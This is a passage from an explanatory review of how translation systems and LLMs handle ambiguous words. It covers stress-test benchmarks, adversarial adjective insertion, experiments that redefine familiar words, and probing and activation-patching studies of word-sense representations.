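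None of these pass rates estimates how often a model mistranslates ordinary text. If a system gets one sentence in a thousand wrong, collecting only its failures from three million sentences would produce a test set of 3,000 sentences on which it scores zero. Zouhar and colleagues call their benchmark a stress test for this reason. Contributors needed about ten attempts for each valid input, so finding failures took some work.

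The selection also makes comparisons between models less fair. Contributors saw translations from some of the models and looked for inputs that those models translated badly, which puts them at a disadvantage. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol were among those models and still came first and second, so their lead is probably real.

### How many of the inputs depend on word meaning

Two linguists developed labels for what makes an input difficult, and an LLM then labelled the whole collection. An input can have several labels. The polysemy label occurs 946 times, which is about 27% of the inputs if each has it at most once. Only metaphor (1,082) and references to a particular culture (986) are more common. The labels describe the input, not the rule a model broke, so 27% is not the share of failures that come from choosing a wrong sense. Zouhar and colleagues don't report separate pass rates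 for polysemy.

Some of the examples are familiar disambiguation errors. In an announcement inviting researchers to submit a "paper" to a workshop, most models used German *Papier*, although German academics would say *Artikel* or *Paper*. Other examples may show a gap in vocabulary. In a French message, *mon pain* (literally "my bread") is slang for the speaker's crush. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote "my bread", and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote "my boyfriend".

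Zouhar and colleagues also let models read the rules before translating, which raised the average pass rate from 7.3% to 89.8%. Some rules give the answer away, such as one requiring that *babka*, which in Polish can mean a grandmother or a cake, be translated as a pastry. Still, the increase suggests that the models could usually produce an acceptable translation once they knew what the difficulty was. When they had to write their own rules first, their average pass rate was only 13.0%. To write the rule about *babka*, a model would already have to know that the sentence is about a pastry and that a translator might get it wrong.

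## Experiments that change the context or redefine the word

Two systems can reach the same accuracy in different ways. If a system correctly translates "spring" as *Frühling* (the season) in a sentence about planting tulips in April, the reason may be "tulips", "April", or simply that the season is a common sense of the word. Changing one word and translating the sentence again can show which. Since everything else stays the same, including the intended sense and how common it is, any difference between the two translations must come from the changed word, unless the system's output is partly random.

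Under the working criterion, the translation should change only if the new word is evidence about the ambiguous word's sense. The experimenter has to judge correctly which words are irrelevant, and this is harder than it seems.

### Words that accompany each sense

Google Translate once translated "spring" in "John met his wife in the hot spring of 1988" into German as *Quelle*, a source of water, although the date shows that the word means the season. When "hot" was removed, it chose the right sense. In *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks*, Emelin, Titov and Sennrich (2020) suspected that such errors were systematic. They thought that translation systems learn which words tend to occur near each sense and then give those words too much weight.

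To test this, they trained six English–German systems, using three network designs and two collections of text. One collection had 15 million sentence pairs from film subtitles, and the other had nearly 5 million from news, parliamentary debates and the web. They chose about 100 English nouns whose unrelated meanings have different German translations, such as "bat", "boot" and "seal". The German sentence in each training pair showed which sense the English noun had, so they could count the words that accompanied each sense. They call these words attractors. "Summer" and "winter" were common attractors for the season sense of "spring", and "hot" and "water" for the water-source sense.

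The counts give every sentence a bias towards each sense of its noun:

bias towards a sense = (sum, over the words in the sentence, of how often each occurs with that sense) / (number of words)

Emelin and colleagues then subtracted the bias towards the right sense from the bias towards the strongest wrong one. As an invented example, suppose that the other words in the sentence about John occur with the season 600 times in total and with the water source 300 times. Without "hot", the sentence has nine words and the difference is (300 − 600) / 9, or about −33, which favours the season. If "hot" occurs 500 times with the water source and 50 times with the season, adding it makes the difference (800 − 650) / 10 = 15, which favours the wrong sense. The date contributes almost nothing to this sum, although a reader can tell from it that the season is meant.

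This crude score predicted errors well. When a mistranslated sentence was compared with a correctly translated one, the mistranslated sentence had the higher score about 85% of the time, assuming no ties. More exactly, the share of comparisons in which it scored higher exceeded the share in which it scored lower by 69 to 73 percentage points, depending on the system. Sentence length was almost no help in predicting errors. The systems made up to 6.1 times as many errors on the 3,000 sentences with the highest scores as on 3,000 random ones. The Transformers, the best of the three designs, chose the right sense in only 77% to 82% of the high-scoring sentences.

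However, common senses have higher counts because they occur in more sentences. Emelin and colleagues built another set from the rarest sense of each noun, and it shared 73% of its sentences with the high-scoring set for subtitles and 64% for the other collection. Much of the correlation could therefore come from the known preference for common senses. To separate the two explanations, they had to alter the sentences.

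### Adding one adjective

In the subtitle sentence "The driver gets out, opens the boot, takes some flowers out to deliver," the Transformer correctly translated "boot" as *Kofferraum*, the luggage compartment of a car. When the researchers changed "the boot" to "the large boot", it produced *den großen Stiefel*, which refers to footwear, although luggage compartments can also be large and nothing else in the sentence had changed. Another system translated "raise capital to rebuild their armies" correctly, but with "new capital" in place of "capital", it produced *eine neue Hauptstadt*, a new capital city.

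A program generated millions of such sentences by inserting an adjective or replacing an existing one. It used several filters to keep the changes harmless:

- The original sentence had at least ten words or punctuation marks, and a German language model could guess the right sense from the rest of the human translation.
- The adjective had already occurred in the training data with the same noun in its intended sense. This was meant to exclude phrases such as "flying bat" in a sentence about baseball.
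- A second language model did not find the altered sentence much less probable than the original.

A change counted as successful only if the system translated the original noun correctly and then switched to the sense associated with the new adjective. Adjectives next to the ambiguous noun worked better than those elsewhere in the sentence. The main test used the 10,000 altered sentences from each collection whose adjectives were most biased towards a wrong sense. Success rates ranged from 4.6% to 24.4%, and the subtitle systems were easier to mislead. Choosing adjectives by their bias was up to 4.25 times as effective as choosing altered sentences at random, so the switches were not just an effect of adding a word.

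Two bilingual judges chose the wrong sense in 11.2% of a sample of altered sentences and 11.5% of a sample of unaltered ones with high bias scores. The adjectives therefore didn't make the sentences noticeably harder for people. But the judges' errors suggest that roughly one sentence in nine was unclear or had the wrong sense label. These sentences could explain many of the switches where the success rate was near 5%, but not most of them where it was 24%.

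Some of the adjectives are also real evidence for a different sense. In "I'm just gonna write a note, and then we'll go", adding "high" before "note" made a system write *Ton*, a musical tone. A person who writes a high note is presumably composing, so a human translator might do the same. The filters relied on human translations that sometimes had the wrong sense, so "vampire" occasionally appeared before "bat" where the word meant a baseball bat.

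An altered sentence that misled one system rarely misled another. Emelin and colleagues measured the overlap between two systems as the number of altered sentences that misled both, divided by the number that misled at least one. Between different network designs, the overlap was 10% to 18% for subtitles and 6% to 9% for the other collection. Between two Transformers trained on the same data from different random starting points, it was still only 25% for subtitles and 12% for the other collection. If the two Transformers failed equally often, an overlap of 25% means that they shared about 40% of their failures.

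If the systems had just absorbed the same word associations from the same data, they should have shared more failures. Many of the altered sentences were probably close calls, where chance differences in training determined whether one adjective changed the chosen word sense. A fixed list of sentences that misled one system is therefore a poor test of another, even if the two are equally vulnerable.

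### Irrelevant words and large language models

No one appears to have published a repetition of this experiment on LLMs. Martelli and colleagues point out that the method needs the system's training data, which is often unavailable, and covers only English-to-German translation. But the training data is needed only to find promising adjectives, so anyone could test a current model on the existing altered sentences.

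In the nearest substitute, models choose between two senses of an English word without translating it. *An Exploration-Analysis-Disambiguation Reasoning Framework for Word Sense Disambiguation with Low-Parameter LLMs* (2026) reports results for Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, each with 4 billion parameters and trained to reason about neighbouring words. Both scored about 0.97 out of 1 when adjectives supported the intended sense, but fell to 0.81 and 0.85 when adjectives were linked to the opposite sense. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, fell from 0.99 to 0.79. Misleading adjectives therefore still affected these small models, although some of the adjectives may have been legitimate evidence for the opposite sense.

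Irrelevant words also affect what larger LLMs write in other tasks. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) compared how models completed sentences such as "His favorite food is" with and without an extra statement in front. After "He likes koalas", GPT-4o completed the sentence with "eucalyptus leaves". They counted how often the completion with the extra statement was closer in meaning to the added word, such as "koalas", than the completion without it was. This would happen half the time if the word had no influence. It happened between 61% and 86% of the time across all 13 models, depending on the model and the measure of similarity.

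Some of their examples involve word sense. In one story, a woman "gave him the green light" for a project, and GPT-3.5 made the envelope of a later invitation bright green, although the idiom has nothing to do with colour. This kind of influence could lead a model to choose the wrong sense of a word when translating. But the experiment doesn't show how often that happens, because a source sentence limits what a translator may write, while an envelope in a story can be any colour.

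*Guilt by Association* (2026) reports that an irrelevant word still influenced the answers when it appeared in a fact about someone else, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". These prompts remove another possible defence of the answer about eucalyptus, that a man's fondness for koalas is at least a fact about him.

### Giving familiar words new meanings

In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) gave words new meanings that no model could have learned in advance, so they did not need any model's training data. They took 150 familiar Mandarin nouns for animals, fruits, vehicles, occupations and musical instruments, and asked models to translate sentences containing them into English. Each prompt included a new definition, such as "apple" for *mǎnóng* (programmer).

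Each new definition appeared with two sentences, one supporting the new meaning ("These ___ are ripe enough to eat") and one supporting the familiar meaning ("I became a ___ many years after graduating"). The prompts introduced the definition in five ways, from an instruction to ignore it to an instruction to use it even if it conflicted with standard Mandarin. This made 6,000 prompts for each of nine models. The models were GPT-5.5, with reasoning turned off, and two sizes each of Qwen3, Llama 3, DeepSeek-LLM and Gemma 3, all of which date from 2025 or earlier.

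Overall, 75.1% of the responses contained only the supplied meaning and 19.0% contained only the familiar one. The models used the supplied meaning in 85.9% of responses when the sentence supported it and in 64.3% when the sentence supported the familiar meaning. In the cases where a model had used the familiar translation when given no definition, the models still used the supplied meaning 71.9% of the time.

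In a sentence about ripeness, a model may adopt the meaning "apple" only because the sentence would otherwise be absurd. A second experiment controlled for this by taking both meanings from the same category. For example, a word for apples now meant red grapes, and either fruit could be ripe enough to eat. The models used the supplied meaning in 79.6% of responses, slightly more often than in the first experiment.

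| How the prompt introduced the definition | Supplied meaning used, different category | Supplied meaning used, same category |
|---|---|---|
| With an instruction to ignore it | 59.7% | 63.4% |
| As a plain dictionary entry | 82.0% | 87.4% |
| As a rule of a newly documented variety of Mandarin | 77.5% | 82.0% |
| As a rule of a language game | 71.7% | 77.3% |
| With an instruction to use it despite standard Mandarin | 84.5% | 87.9% |

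Word frequency had a modest effect. In the first experiment, the models used the supplied meaning for 70.9% of the most common words and 79.0% of the least common ones. A familiar meaning therefore seems harder to displace if the word is common, though the models usually used the supplied meaning even for the most common words. The frequency effect in DiBiMT is different because it concerns how common one sense of a word is compared with its other senses. Wu and colleagues avoided words with several prominent senses, so their models had to replace a familiar meaning rather than choose between two.

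Replacing "means" with "may mean" reduced use of the supplied meaning from 75.1% to 57.3%, and every model used it less. The sentence also made a larger difference with "may mean". The models used the supplied meaning in 75.3% of cases when the sentence supported it and 39.4% when it did not. This is consistent with the odds calculation for "pen", in which weaker evidence from the definition gives the sentence more influence.

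### Larger models and models that reason

In all four model families, the larger version used the supplied meaning more often than the smaller one. Overall rates ranged from 25% for the smaller DeepSeek model to 98% for the larger Gemma model.

This reverses an earlier finding. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), by McKenzie and colleagues, includes questions that redefine a familiar word or symbol, for example by setting π to 462 and asking for its first digit. The smallest model in every series scored above chance, but in more than half of the series the largest model scored at chance or below. The proposed explanation was that larger models are more strongly biased toward the usual definitions.

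Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, gave 1,244 items from that test to newer models. GPT-6-astra followed the new definition on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%. When the researchers removed only the definition from the question, both GPT models used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time. Both GPT models could therefore switch from a familiar meaning to a new one when the prompt stated it. However, the items have been public since 2023, so some may have been in the models' training data.

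Wu and colleagues repeated their first experiment with reasoning turned on for GPT-5.5 and both Qwen3 models. When told to ignore the definition, GPT-5.5 went from using the supplied meaning in 29.1% of responses to never using it, and it gave the familiar meaning in 97.0%. With the other four wordings, it used the supplied meaning almost every time. Across all five wordings, use of the supplied meaning rose from 56.7% to 98.6% for the smaller Qwen3 model and from 88.4% to 99.6% for the larger one. Rates this high mean both Qwen3 models must have used the definition nearly every time they were told to ignore it.

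### Following an instruction or copying a word

The 75.1% and the effects of wording and sentence show that these models' translations don't depend only on how often a word has had a particular meaning. But they don't show that the models understood the new meaning, because the prompt contained the English word "apple". A model could succeed by copying that word in place of the Mandarin noun, without using anything it knew about apples.

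The responses to opposite instructions help to separate these possibilities. The table gives the share of responses with the supplied meaning for four of the models, without reasoning:

| Model | Told to ignore it, sentence supports familiar meaning | Told to ignore it, sentence supports supplied meaning | Told to use it, sentence supports familiar meaning | Told to use it, sentence supports supplied meaning |
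|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 31% | 74% | 94% | 98% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 94% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-LLM, 7 billion | 4% | 39% | 8% | 50% |

An average over all nine models hides differences in how they responded. Gemma appears to have copied the supplied word, since it used it almost every time, whatever the instruction or the sentence. The DeepSeek model mostly disregarded the instructions and used the new meaning mainly when it made the sentence sensible. GPT-5.5 usually followed the instructions, but when it was told to ignore the definition and the familiar word made the sentence absurd, it used the definition more than half the time. When told to ignore the supplied meaning, seven of the nine models still used it in most of their responses, all except GPT-5.5 and this DeepSeek model.

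GPT-5.5 with reasoning didn't simply copy the English word from the prompt, because it also correctly left the word out even though the prompt contained it. But following an instruction about one word still requires little knowledge of what the word means. A harder test would define *mǎnóng* by a description, such as a round fruit that grows on trees and goes into cider, so that the model had to work out the English word itself. Wu and colleagues did not try this.

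A word's familiar meaning can also affect a model's probabilities without changing its answer. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured this effect in English with 11 open models of up to 9 billion parameters. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and instructs the model to give a related word, and the score is how much more probable "forest" is than "hospital" as the model's answer. A control prompt gives the same definition to "class", which is not strongly associated with hospitals. In one small Gemma model, the odds in favour of "forest" were about 19 million to 1 for "class" and about 3,000 to 1 for "doctor". The model favoured "forest" in both cases, so an accuracy score would not show the difference. On average, using a word like "doctor" instead of a control word reduced the odds in all 11 models, by a factor of about 4 to 15.

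### Whether translations stay the same when they should

The adjective experiment by Emelin and colleagues tests only stability, so a program that always wrote *Kofferraum* for "boot" would pass every item about cars. The switches to *Stiefel* show that the Transformer responded to context, but it gave the word "large" more weight than the clue that a driver was opening the boot to take out flowers. By the working criterion, these systems failed on stability in up to about a quarter of the sentences chosen to mislead them.

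For Wu and colleagues, the instruction determines what counts as irrelevant. Under a firm instruction to use the new definition, the sentence should not affect the noun. GPT-5.5 and the larger Gemma model met this condition almost perfectly, while the DeepSeek model's rate rose from 8% to 50% when the sentence changed. Under an instruction to ignore the definition, the definition should not affect the noun, but Gemma failed this condition almost completely.

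The position of the definition in the prompt should not matter either. The models used the supplied meaning in 75.5% of responses when two copies of the definition came between the instructions and the Mandarin sentence, and in 86.6% when one copy came before the instructions and the other after the sentence. When the prompt told the models to ignore the definition, the rate still rose from 61.9% with the first layout to 77.8% with the second. The layouts also had different line breaks, which are equally irrelevant to a word's meaning.

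Even without a new definition, an odd sentence could change how models translated an ordinary noun. They used an accepted translation of the familiar meaning 85.6% of the time in sentences that suited the noun and 71.0% in sentences that did not, such as one about butterflies being ripe enough to eat. The checking program may have missed some good synonyms, but it used the same list of accepted words for both kinds of sentence. A reader might reasonably suspect a typing error in the Mandarin, but a translator should still write "butterflies" because that is what the Mandarin word means.

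GPT-5.5 with reasoning came closest to meeting both halves of the criterion. It switched meanings when the instructions changed, and when told to ignore the definition, it gave the familiar word 97% of the time, even though that word was absurd in half of those sentences. But its prompts specified which meaning to consider, whereas a sentence about a driver opening a large boot doesn't specify which meaning of "boot" applies.

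## What models represent internally about a word's sense

If a system translates the "boot" of a car as *Stiefel* (footwear), its output doesn't show whether it failed to represent the intended sense or represented it and still ranked the wrong German word higher. Researchers have tried to distinguish these cases by examining the vectors inside the network.

### How a probe works

Translation systems and LLMs process a sentence in a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vector for every word, mixes in information from other words, and passes new vectors to the next layer. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on these vectors. To probe for the senses of "shot", the researcher collects sentences with sense labels, runs them through the model without changing it, and saves the vector for "shot" from one layer. The simplest probe gives each sense a score:

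score(sense) = w · h + b

Here h is the saved vector, and the probe learns a list of weights w and a number b for each sense. It predicts the sense with the highest score. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences.

High probe accuracy shows that a word's sense can be predicted from its vector, but not that the model uses this information. Suppose the vector for "shot" only records that "whiskey" is nearby. The probe can learn from its labelled examples that "whiskey" goes with the small drink, even if the model never makes that connection when it translates. Low accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the information may be in a form that a simple probe can't detect.

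*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes this as the difference between an association and the effect of an intervention. To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change something inside it and observe what happens. They can switch off part of the network, which is called ablation, or copy a vector the model computed for one input into its processing of another, which is called activation patching.

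Evidence from probes can conflict with evidence from altering a model's internal features. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports an experiment on relations between words, such as that between "insect" and "bee". The researchers used probes to rank internal features by their relevance to these relations, then altered the top-ranked features. The changes had strong effects in Llama 3.1 but minimal effects in GPT-2.

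### Early studies of translation systems

In *Exploring Word Sense Disambiguation Abilities of Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2018), Marvin and Koehn probed English–French systems with one to four encoder layers, using 426 labelled sentences containing "right", "like", "last" or "case". The probe's average accuracy was 76%, 88%, 85% and 74% for one, two, three and four layers. These figures are too noisy to show whether accuracy rises with depth, as it should if deeper encoders absorb more context. For "last", the test set had only about 19 sentences, so the difference between 84% and 100% was three sentences. One sense of "last" also accounted for 94% of its examples, so a probe could score well on it without any information about context.

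Tang and colleagues studied attention, the weights that the decoder gives to the source vectors, in the German–English systems they had tested on ContraWSD. They expected the decoder to give more weight to the surrounding words when translating an ambiguous noun, because those words contain clues to its meaning. Instead, their Transformer gave the ambiguous noun's own vector an average weight of 0.74, compared with 0.69 for nouns in general and 0.57 for all words. They inferred that the encoder had already put the relevant context into the noun's vector.

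In *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation*, Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2019) used a probe that took a vector for a German noun and a vector for a candidate translation and predicted whether they matched. For English, the probe was right 63.2% of the time with the noun's fixed vector, which is the same in every sentence, and 97.2% of the time with the vector from the encoder's top layer. Vectors from the decoder raised this only to 98.3%. Accuracy rose with each encoder layer, unlike in Marvin and Koehn's study, which had about a hundredth as many examples and compared separate systems rather than layers of the same one.

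The 97.2% may be too high, though. Tang and colleagues drew their test items at random from about 50,000 pairs of a noun and a candidate translation, with roughly seven pairs per sentence. If they didn't keep all the pairs from a sentence on the same side of the train-test split, the probe was trained on most of the test sentences with other candidates. It could then have memorised some answers from vectors unique to each sentence, which it could not do with the fixed vectors.

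### Rare senses in translation encoders

Martelli and colleagues ran a harder version of this experiment, testing on DiBiMT's English sentences. For each of ten translation systems, they trained a two-layer classifier on the encoder, using SemCor and the sense-labelled definitions and examples in WordNet. They removed DiBiMT's sentences from the training data. For comparison, they tested the classifiers on a standard WSD collection, in which common senses are much more frequent than in DiBiMT.

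| Source of the vectors, or method | Standard collection | DiBiMT sentences |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200, largest version | 80.6% | 53.3% |
| BERT-large | 79.5% | 46.7% |
| M2M100, larger version | 78.1% | 33.0% |
| OPUS, bilingual versions | 73.9% | 25.8% |
| OPUS, multilingual version | 68.3% | 12.5% |
| BERT-large with random weights | 57.1% | 12.3% |
| Always the most frequent sense | 60.9% | 12.8% |
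| Random choice among the word's senses | 26.7% | 15.2% |

A probe's score can be misleading. The network with random weights had learned nothing about language, but the classifier trained on it still got 57.1% on the standard collection, probably because it learned which sense of each word was common. On DiBiMT, choosing the most common sense does worse than choosing at random, so frequency alone can't explain NLLB-200's 53.3% there. Its vectors must contain information about the sense that comes from the rest of the sentence. The multilingual OPUS encoder did no better than random weights on DiBiMT.

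Most of the classifiers' training examples used words in their common senses, so some of the errors on DiBiMT may come from the classifiers rather than the encoder.

BERT is an encoder that learned by filling in missing words in ordinary text, without any translation. It still did better than every translation encoder except the two or three best from the NLLB-200 family, some of which are much larger. This fits the suggestion that LLMs do well on DiBiMT partly because they learned from ordinary text.

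Martelli and colleagues compared each encoder with its complete translation system, using only the sentences whose translations contained a listed good or bad word. Across the ten systems, the correlation between the classifier's accuracy and translation accuracy was 0.95. They concluded that the decoder uses the encoder's final vectors to disambiguate. It must do so to some extent, because those vectors are its only source of information about the English sentence. But the correlation doesn't show that the decoder uses the same information as the classifier. A better-trained system is likely to do well on both measures, and the ten systems come from only four families, with four versions of NLLB-200 and two systems from each of the others. The researchers didn't alter any vectors to see whether the translations changed.

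The M2M100 and OPUS systems were exceptions to the pattern. For both M2M100 systems, the classifier chose the right sense more often than the translation did, so the decoder may not have used all the available information. The OPUS systems translated better than their encoders' scores would suggest. A decoder also learns which target words go together, which can make up for a vague source vector. The classifier may also have had the harder task, as ESCHER did, because it had to choose among WordNet senses.

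### Translating into one language or many

OPUS has bilingual versions, each for one target language, and a multilingual version for many. They have the same design and a similar number of parameters. The bilingual version translated more DiBiMT words correctly in all seven languages available for comparison. The gap was smallest in Spanish, where the bilingual version scored 37.4% and the multilingual version 25.6%, and largest in Chinese, where they scored 34.5% and 9.8%. The bilingual encoders also contained more information about rare senses.

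Martelli and colleagues suggest that a multilingual system of limited size loses rare senses to make room for more languages, which they call budgeting. As far as they know, the multilingual version was trained on the bilingual versions' combined data, so a lack of data is not an obvious alternative explanation. But they didn't vary the number of languages while keeping everything else fixed. Covering many languages can't be a serious handicap in every system, because the best encoder in their experiment belongs to NLLB-200, which covers about 200. It has many more parameters, so the harm from adding languages may depend on a system's capacity.

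### Good translations that a system ranks too low

A translation system might also choose a wrong sense because its search never reaches the right sentence. Greedy decoding keeps only the most probable piece at each step, so in the invented *Schlange* example it would write "snake" and miss the version with "line". Beam search reduces this risk by extending several partial translations at each step and keeping the best ones. The number it keeps is the beam size, so a beam size of 100 yields 100 candidates.

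Martelli and colleagues ran nine systems with beam sizes of 1 (greedy decoding), 5, 20 and 100. They first scored each system's top-ranked translation. Then they ran an oracle test, which counts a sentence as correct if any candidate translation contains a good word.

| System | Greedy decoding | Top candidate of 100 | Any of 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200, best version in this test | 52.4% | 54.0% | 68.2% |
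| OPUS, bilingual versions | 35.0% | 35.8% | 57.3% |
| M2M100, larger version | 30.9% | 31.4% | 46.6% |
| OPUS, multilingual version | 19.9% | 20.9% | 25.8% |
| Average of all nine systems | 35.8% | 36.7% | 50.8% |

With 100 candidates, the oracle's accuracy was 15 points higher than greedy decoding's, but the systems' own top choices improved by less than one point. Beam search can miss the most probable sentence, so the researchers also pooled all 126 outputs from the four beam sizes and took the most probable one, which was only about 1.4 points better than greedy decoding. Poor search therefore explains few of the errors. In many cases, the system found a good translation but gave a bad one a higher probability.

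This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seems. A bilingual dictionary that listed every German translation of "shot" would do very well on the oracle test without using the sentence at all, because one of those translations is probably right in any sentence. A good candidate among 100 may likewise show only that the system has learned the word's possible translations. A fairer test would check whether the good candidate ranks higher when the context supports it. For example, *Gläschen* should rank higher for a shot of whiskey than for a nurse's shot, even if it comes first in neither.

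If the good candidate does rise but still loses, the system has used the context but given it too little weight, as when the prior outweighs the evidence in the "pen" calculation. Martelli and colleagues conclude that the systems have an intrinsic bias toward frequent senses. Their best evidence is that about three quarters of the errors expressed a more common sense. The oracle test alone doesn't establish the bias, because it shows only that bad translations beat good ones. Some good candidates may also have lost for unrelated reasons, such as the probability of the right sense being split among several synonyms.

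The bilingual and multilingual OPUS versions seem to fail in different ways. The oracle added 22 points for the bilingual versions, so choosing better among their candidates could help a lot. It added only 6 for the multilingual version, where about three quarters of the scored sentences had no good candidate and so would not be fixed by better selection.

### The layers where senses separate in LLMs

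Most LLMs read from left to right, so the vector for a word can reflect only that word and the ones before it. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) followed such vectors through GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (32 billion). The study used only English. For each model, they used about 160 pairs of sentences in which the same word has unrelated meanings, such as a river bank and a bank that holds money, and about 90 pairs in which the meanings are related, such as the two kinds of "mouse".

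They measured the cosine distance between the two vectors for a word, which is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. In Qwen, the typical distance was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle layers and 0.42 in the late layers. The distance also peaked in the middle layers of the other two models, though less sharply in Llama (0.48, 0.55 and 0.48).

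Part of this distance may reflect differences other than word sense. In one pair, a grizzly bear catches salmon and a woman can't bear her grief, so the two uses also differ in grammar and in the words before them. Scott and colleagues compared their results with distances for ordinary words in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama's middle layers, those distances were less than half as large as the distances between different senses. A better control would use the same sense of a word in two very different sentences.

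Some of the pairs also put the clue after the ambiguous word, including "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". A left-to-right model has processed the same words when it reaches "pen", so its vector for "pen" must be the same in both sentences.

Other studies only partly support the middle-layer result. Navigli cites work from 2025 in which DeBERTa-v3, an encoder that reads in both directions, separated senses best in layers 7 and 8. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, found that deeper layers help distinguish a word's meanings. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports nearly the opposite pattern, with probes on two versions of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model becoming less accurate at intermediate depths and recovering only partly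 in later layers.

The Gemma result may not contradict the others, because the Gemma probes had to choose among the 1,000 most frequent senses in the training data, across all words. A probe that only recognises the word "bank" can rule out nearly all of them and pick that word's most common sense. If the middle layers keep less information about which word it was, accuracy could fall there even while the representations of the two senses of "bank" move apart.

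*Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) describes an experiment with invented words, some with two unrelated meanings and some with one broad meaning. When a sentence settled which of two unrelated meanings applied, the model's vectors changed accordingly, especially in the middle layers, but they didn't when a sentence narrowed a broad meaning. If real words behave the same way, a model could read "wall" without representing whether the wall is indoors, and would choose between *Wand* and *Mauer* only when it writes German. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't include any translation.

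### Similar vectors, different predictions

Scott and colleagues also measured how much the model's predictions for the next word differed between the two sentences. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P, Q) = sum over all possible next words of P(word) × log [P(word) / Q(word)]

P and Q are the predictions in the two contexts, and the divergence is 0 if they are identical. In GPT-2, the average divergence for words with unrelated meanings rose from 2.1 in the early layers to 10.7 in the middle and 16.5 in the late layers. The predictions differed most in the late layers, where the vectors had moved closer together again.

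Two senses of a word can have very similar vectors and still lead a model to produce different words. As a simplified example, suppose the vectors for two senses are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine distance is only 0.02 because they share the large first number. But suppose the output step uses only the second number, multiplying it by 5 to get the log odds that the next word is "deposit". The probability of "deposit" is then 99.3% for the first vector and 0.7% for the second. A small distance between the vectors for two senses is therefore poor evidence that a model has confused them.

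To test whether the vectors affect the predictions, Scott and colleagues patched a vector from one sentence into the other and compared the ten most probable next words. For words with unrelated meanings, 23–34% of the predictions after an early-layer patch matched those of the sentence that supplied the vector. This rose to 66–79% for middle layers and about 95% for late ones.

The late-layer result is close to guaranteed if the patch replaces the vector from which the model predicts the next word, since few later steps could change the outcome. Results from the middle layers are more informative because many layers still follow. Even in the middle layers, the patch transfers everything the vector contains about the earlier words, including grammar, so it doesn't isolate the sense.

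### How attention heads learn to use the clue

Each layer of an LLM has several attention heads, which move information from earlier words to the current one. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that connect an ambiguous noun to the word that settles its sense. They used English sentence pairs such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". Some pairs use the noun in the same sense both times, which Scott and colleagues' comparison lacked. People had rated how related the two uses of each noun were, and the researchers measured how well the distances between a model's vectors explained the variation in these ratings.

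They tested the Pythia models, whose developers published copies saved at many points in training. At the end of training, the vectors explained 15% of the variation for the smallest model (14 million parameters), 52% for a larger one (410 million), and 60% for the best (6.9 billion). Individual human raters reached 64%. Most of the smallest model's improvement came in the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps. During the same period, two heads in its third layer began to attend more to words like "marinated".

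One of these heads followed a positional rule. When the researchers changed "friendly lamb" to "friendly sort of lamb", it attended mainly to "of", the word just before the noun. The other still attended to "friendly", but neither head reliably attended to the clue when it was a verb. In the 410-million-parameter model, some heads attended to the clue after both kinds of change. These heads come closer to the working criterion, because the words "sort of" don't affect the sense of "lamb".

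To find out whether the heads mattered, the researchers disabled their attention patterns and repeated the comparison with human ratings. In the smallest model, this lowered the score more than disabling other heads in the same layer did, and the difference was about a fifth of the normal score. In the larger model, the extra loss was tiny on average and absent in the best-performing layer. Other heads probably do the same work there, so a head can look specialised without being necessary. The experiment measured only vector similarity, so it doesn't show whether disabling the heads would change the next word a model writes.

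### Changing representations during translation

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, applied patching to translation in EuroLLM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters. The model translated single words after seeing a few examples. In one illustration, the researchers had it translate the word for "mill" between several pairs of languages and averaged its internal vectors. They then inserted the average while the model was translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. If the model then writes *moulin* (mill), the inserted vectors determine the output's meaning but not its language.

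Patching also changed how the model translated ambiguous words. Without it, the model translated French *avocat* (lawyer or avocado) as "avocado". When the researchers took vectors for the lawyer concept from other language pairs and inserted them into a French–English prompt for an unrelated word, the model wrote "attorney". Patching also changed the translation of Spanish *mañana* from "morning" to "tomorrow". Körner and colleagues explain that averaging over many languages removes an ambiguity found in only one of them and leaves the main sense that the languages share.

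This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy that the representation of a sense can determine the translation, because the researchers changed the representation and the translation changed too. But they give only individual examples from their reading of the outputs and don't count how often patching changed a sense. The prompts also had no sentence around the word, so "avocado" was a reasonable translation of *avocat*, and the experiment doesn't show how a model uses context to choose between the word's two senses.

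Lasnier and colleagues intervened on three families of LLMs as they translated whole sentences in 20 translation directions. When they disabled the heads associated with preserving meaning, the models got worse specifically at that part of the task. Adjusting 1% of the relevant heads let the models translate without an instruction about as well as with one. But these experiments concern the meaning of the sentence in general, not the sense of an ambiguous word.

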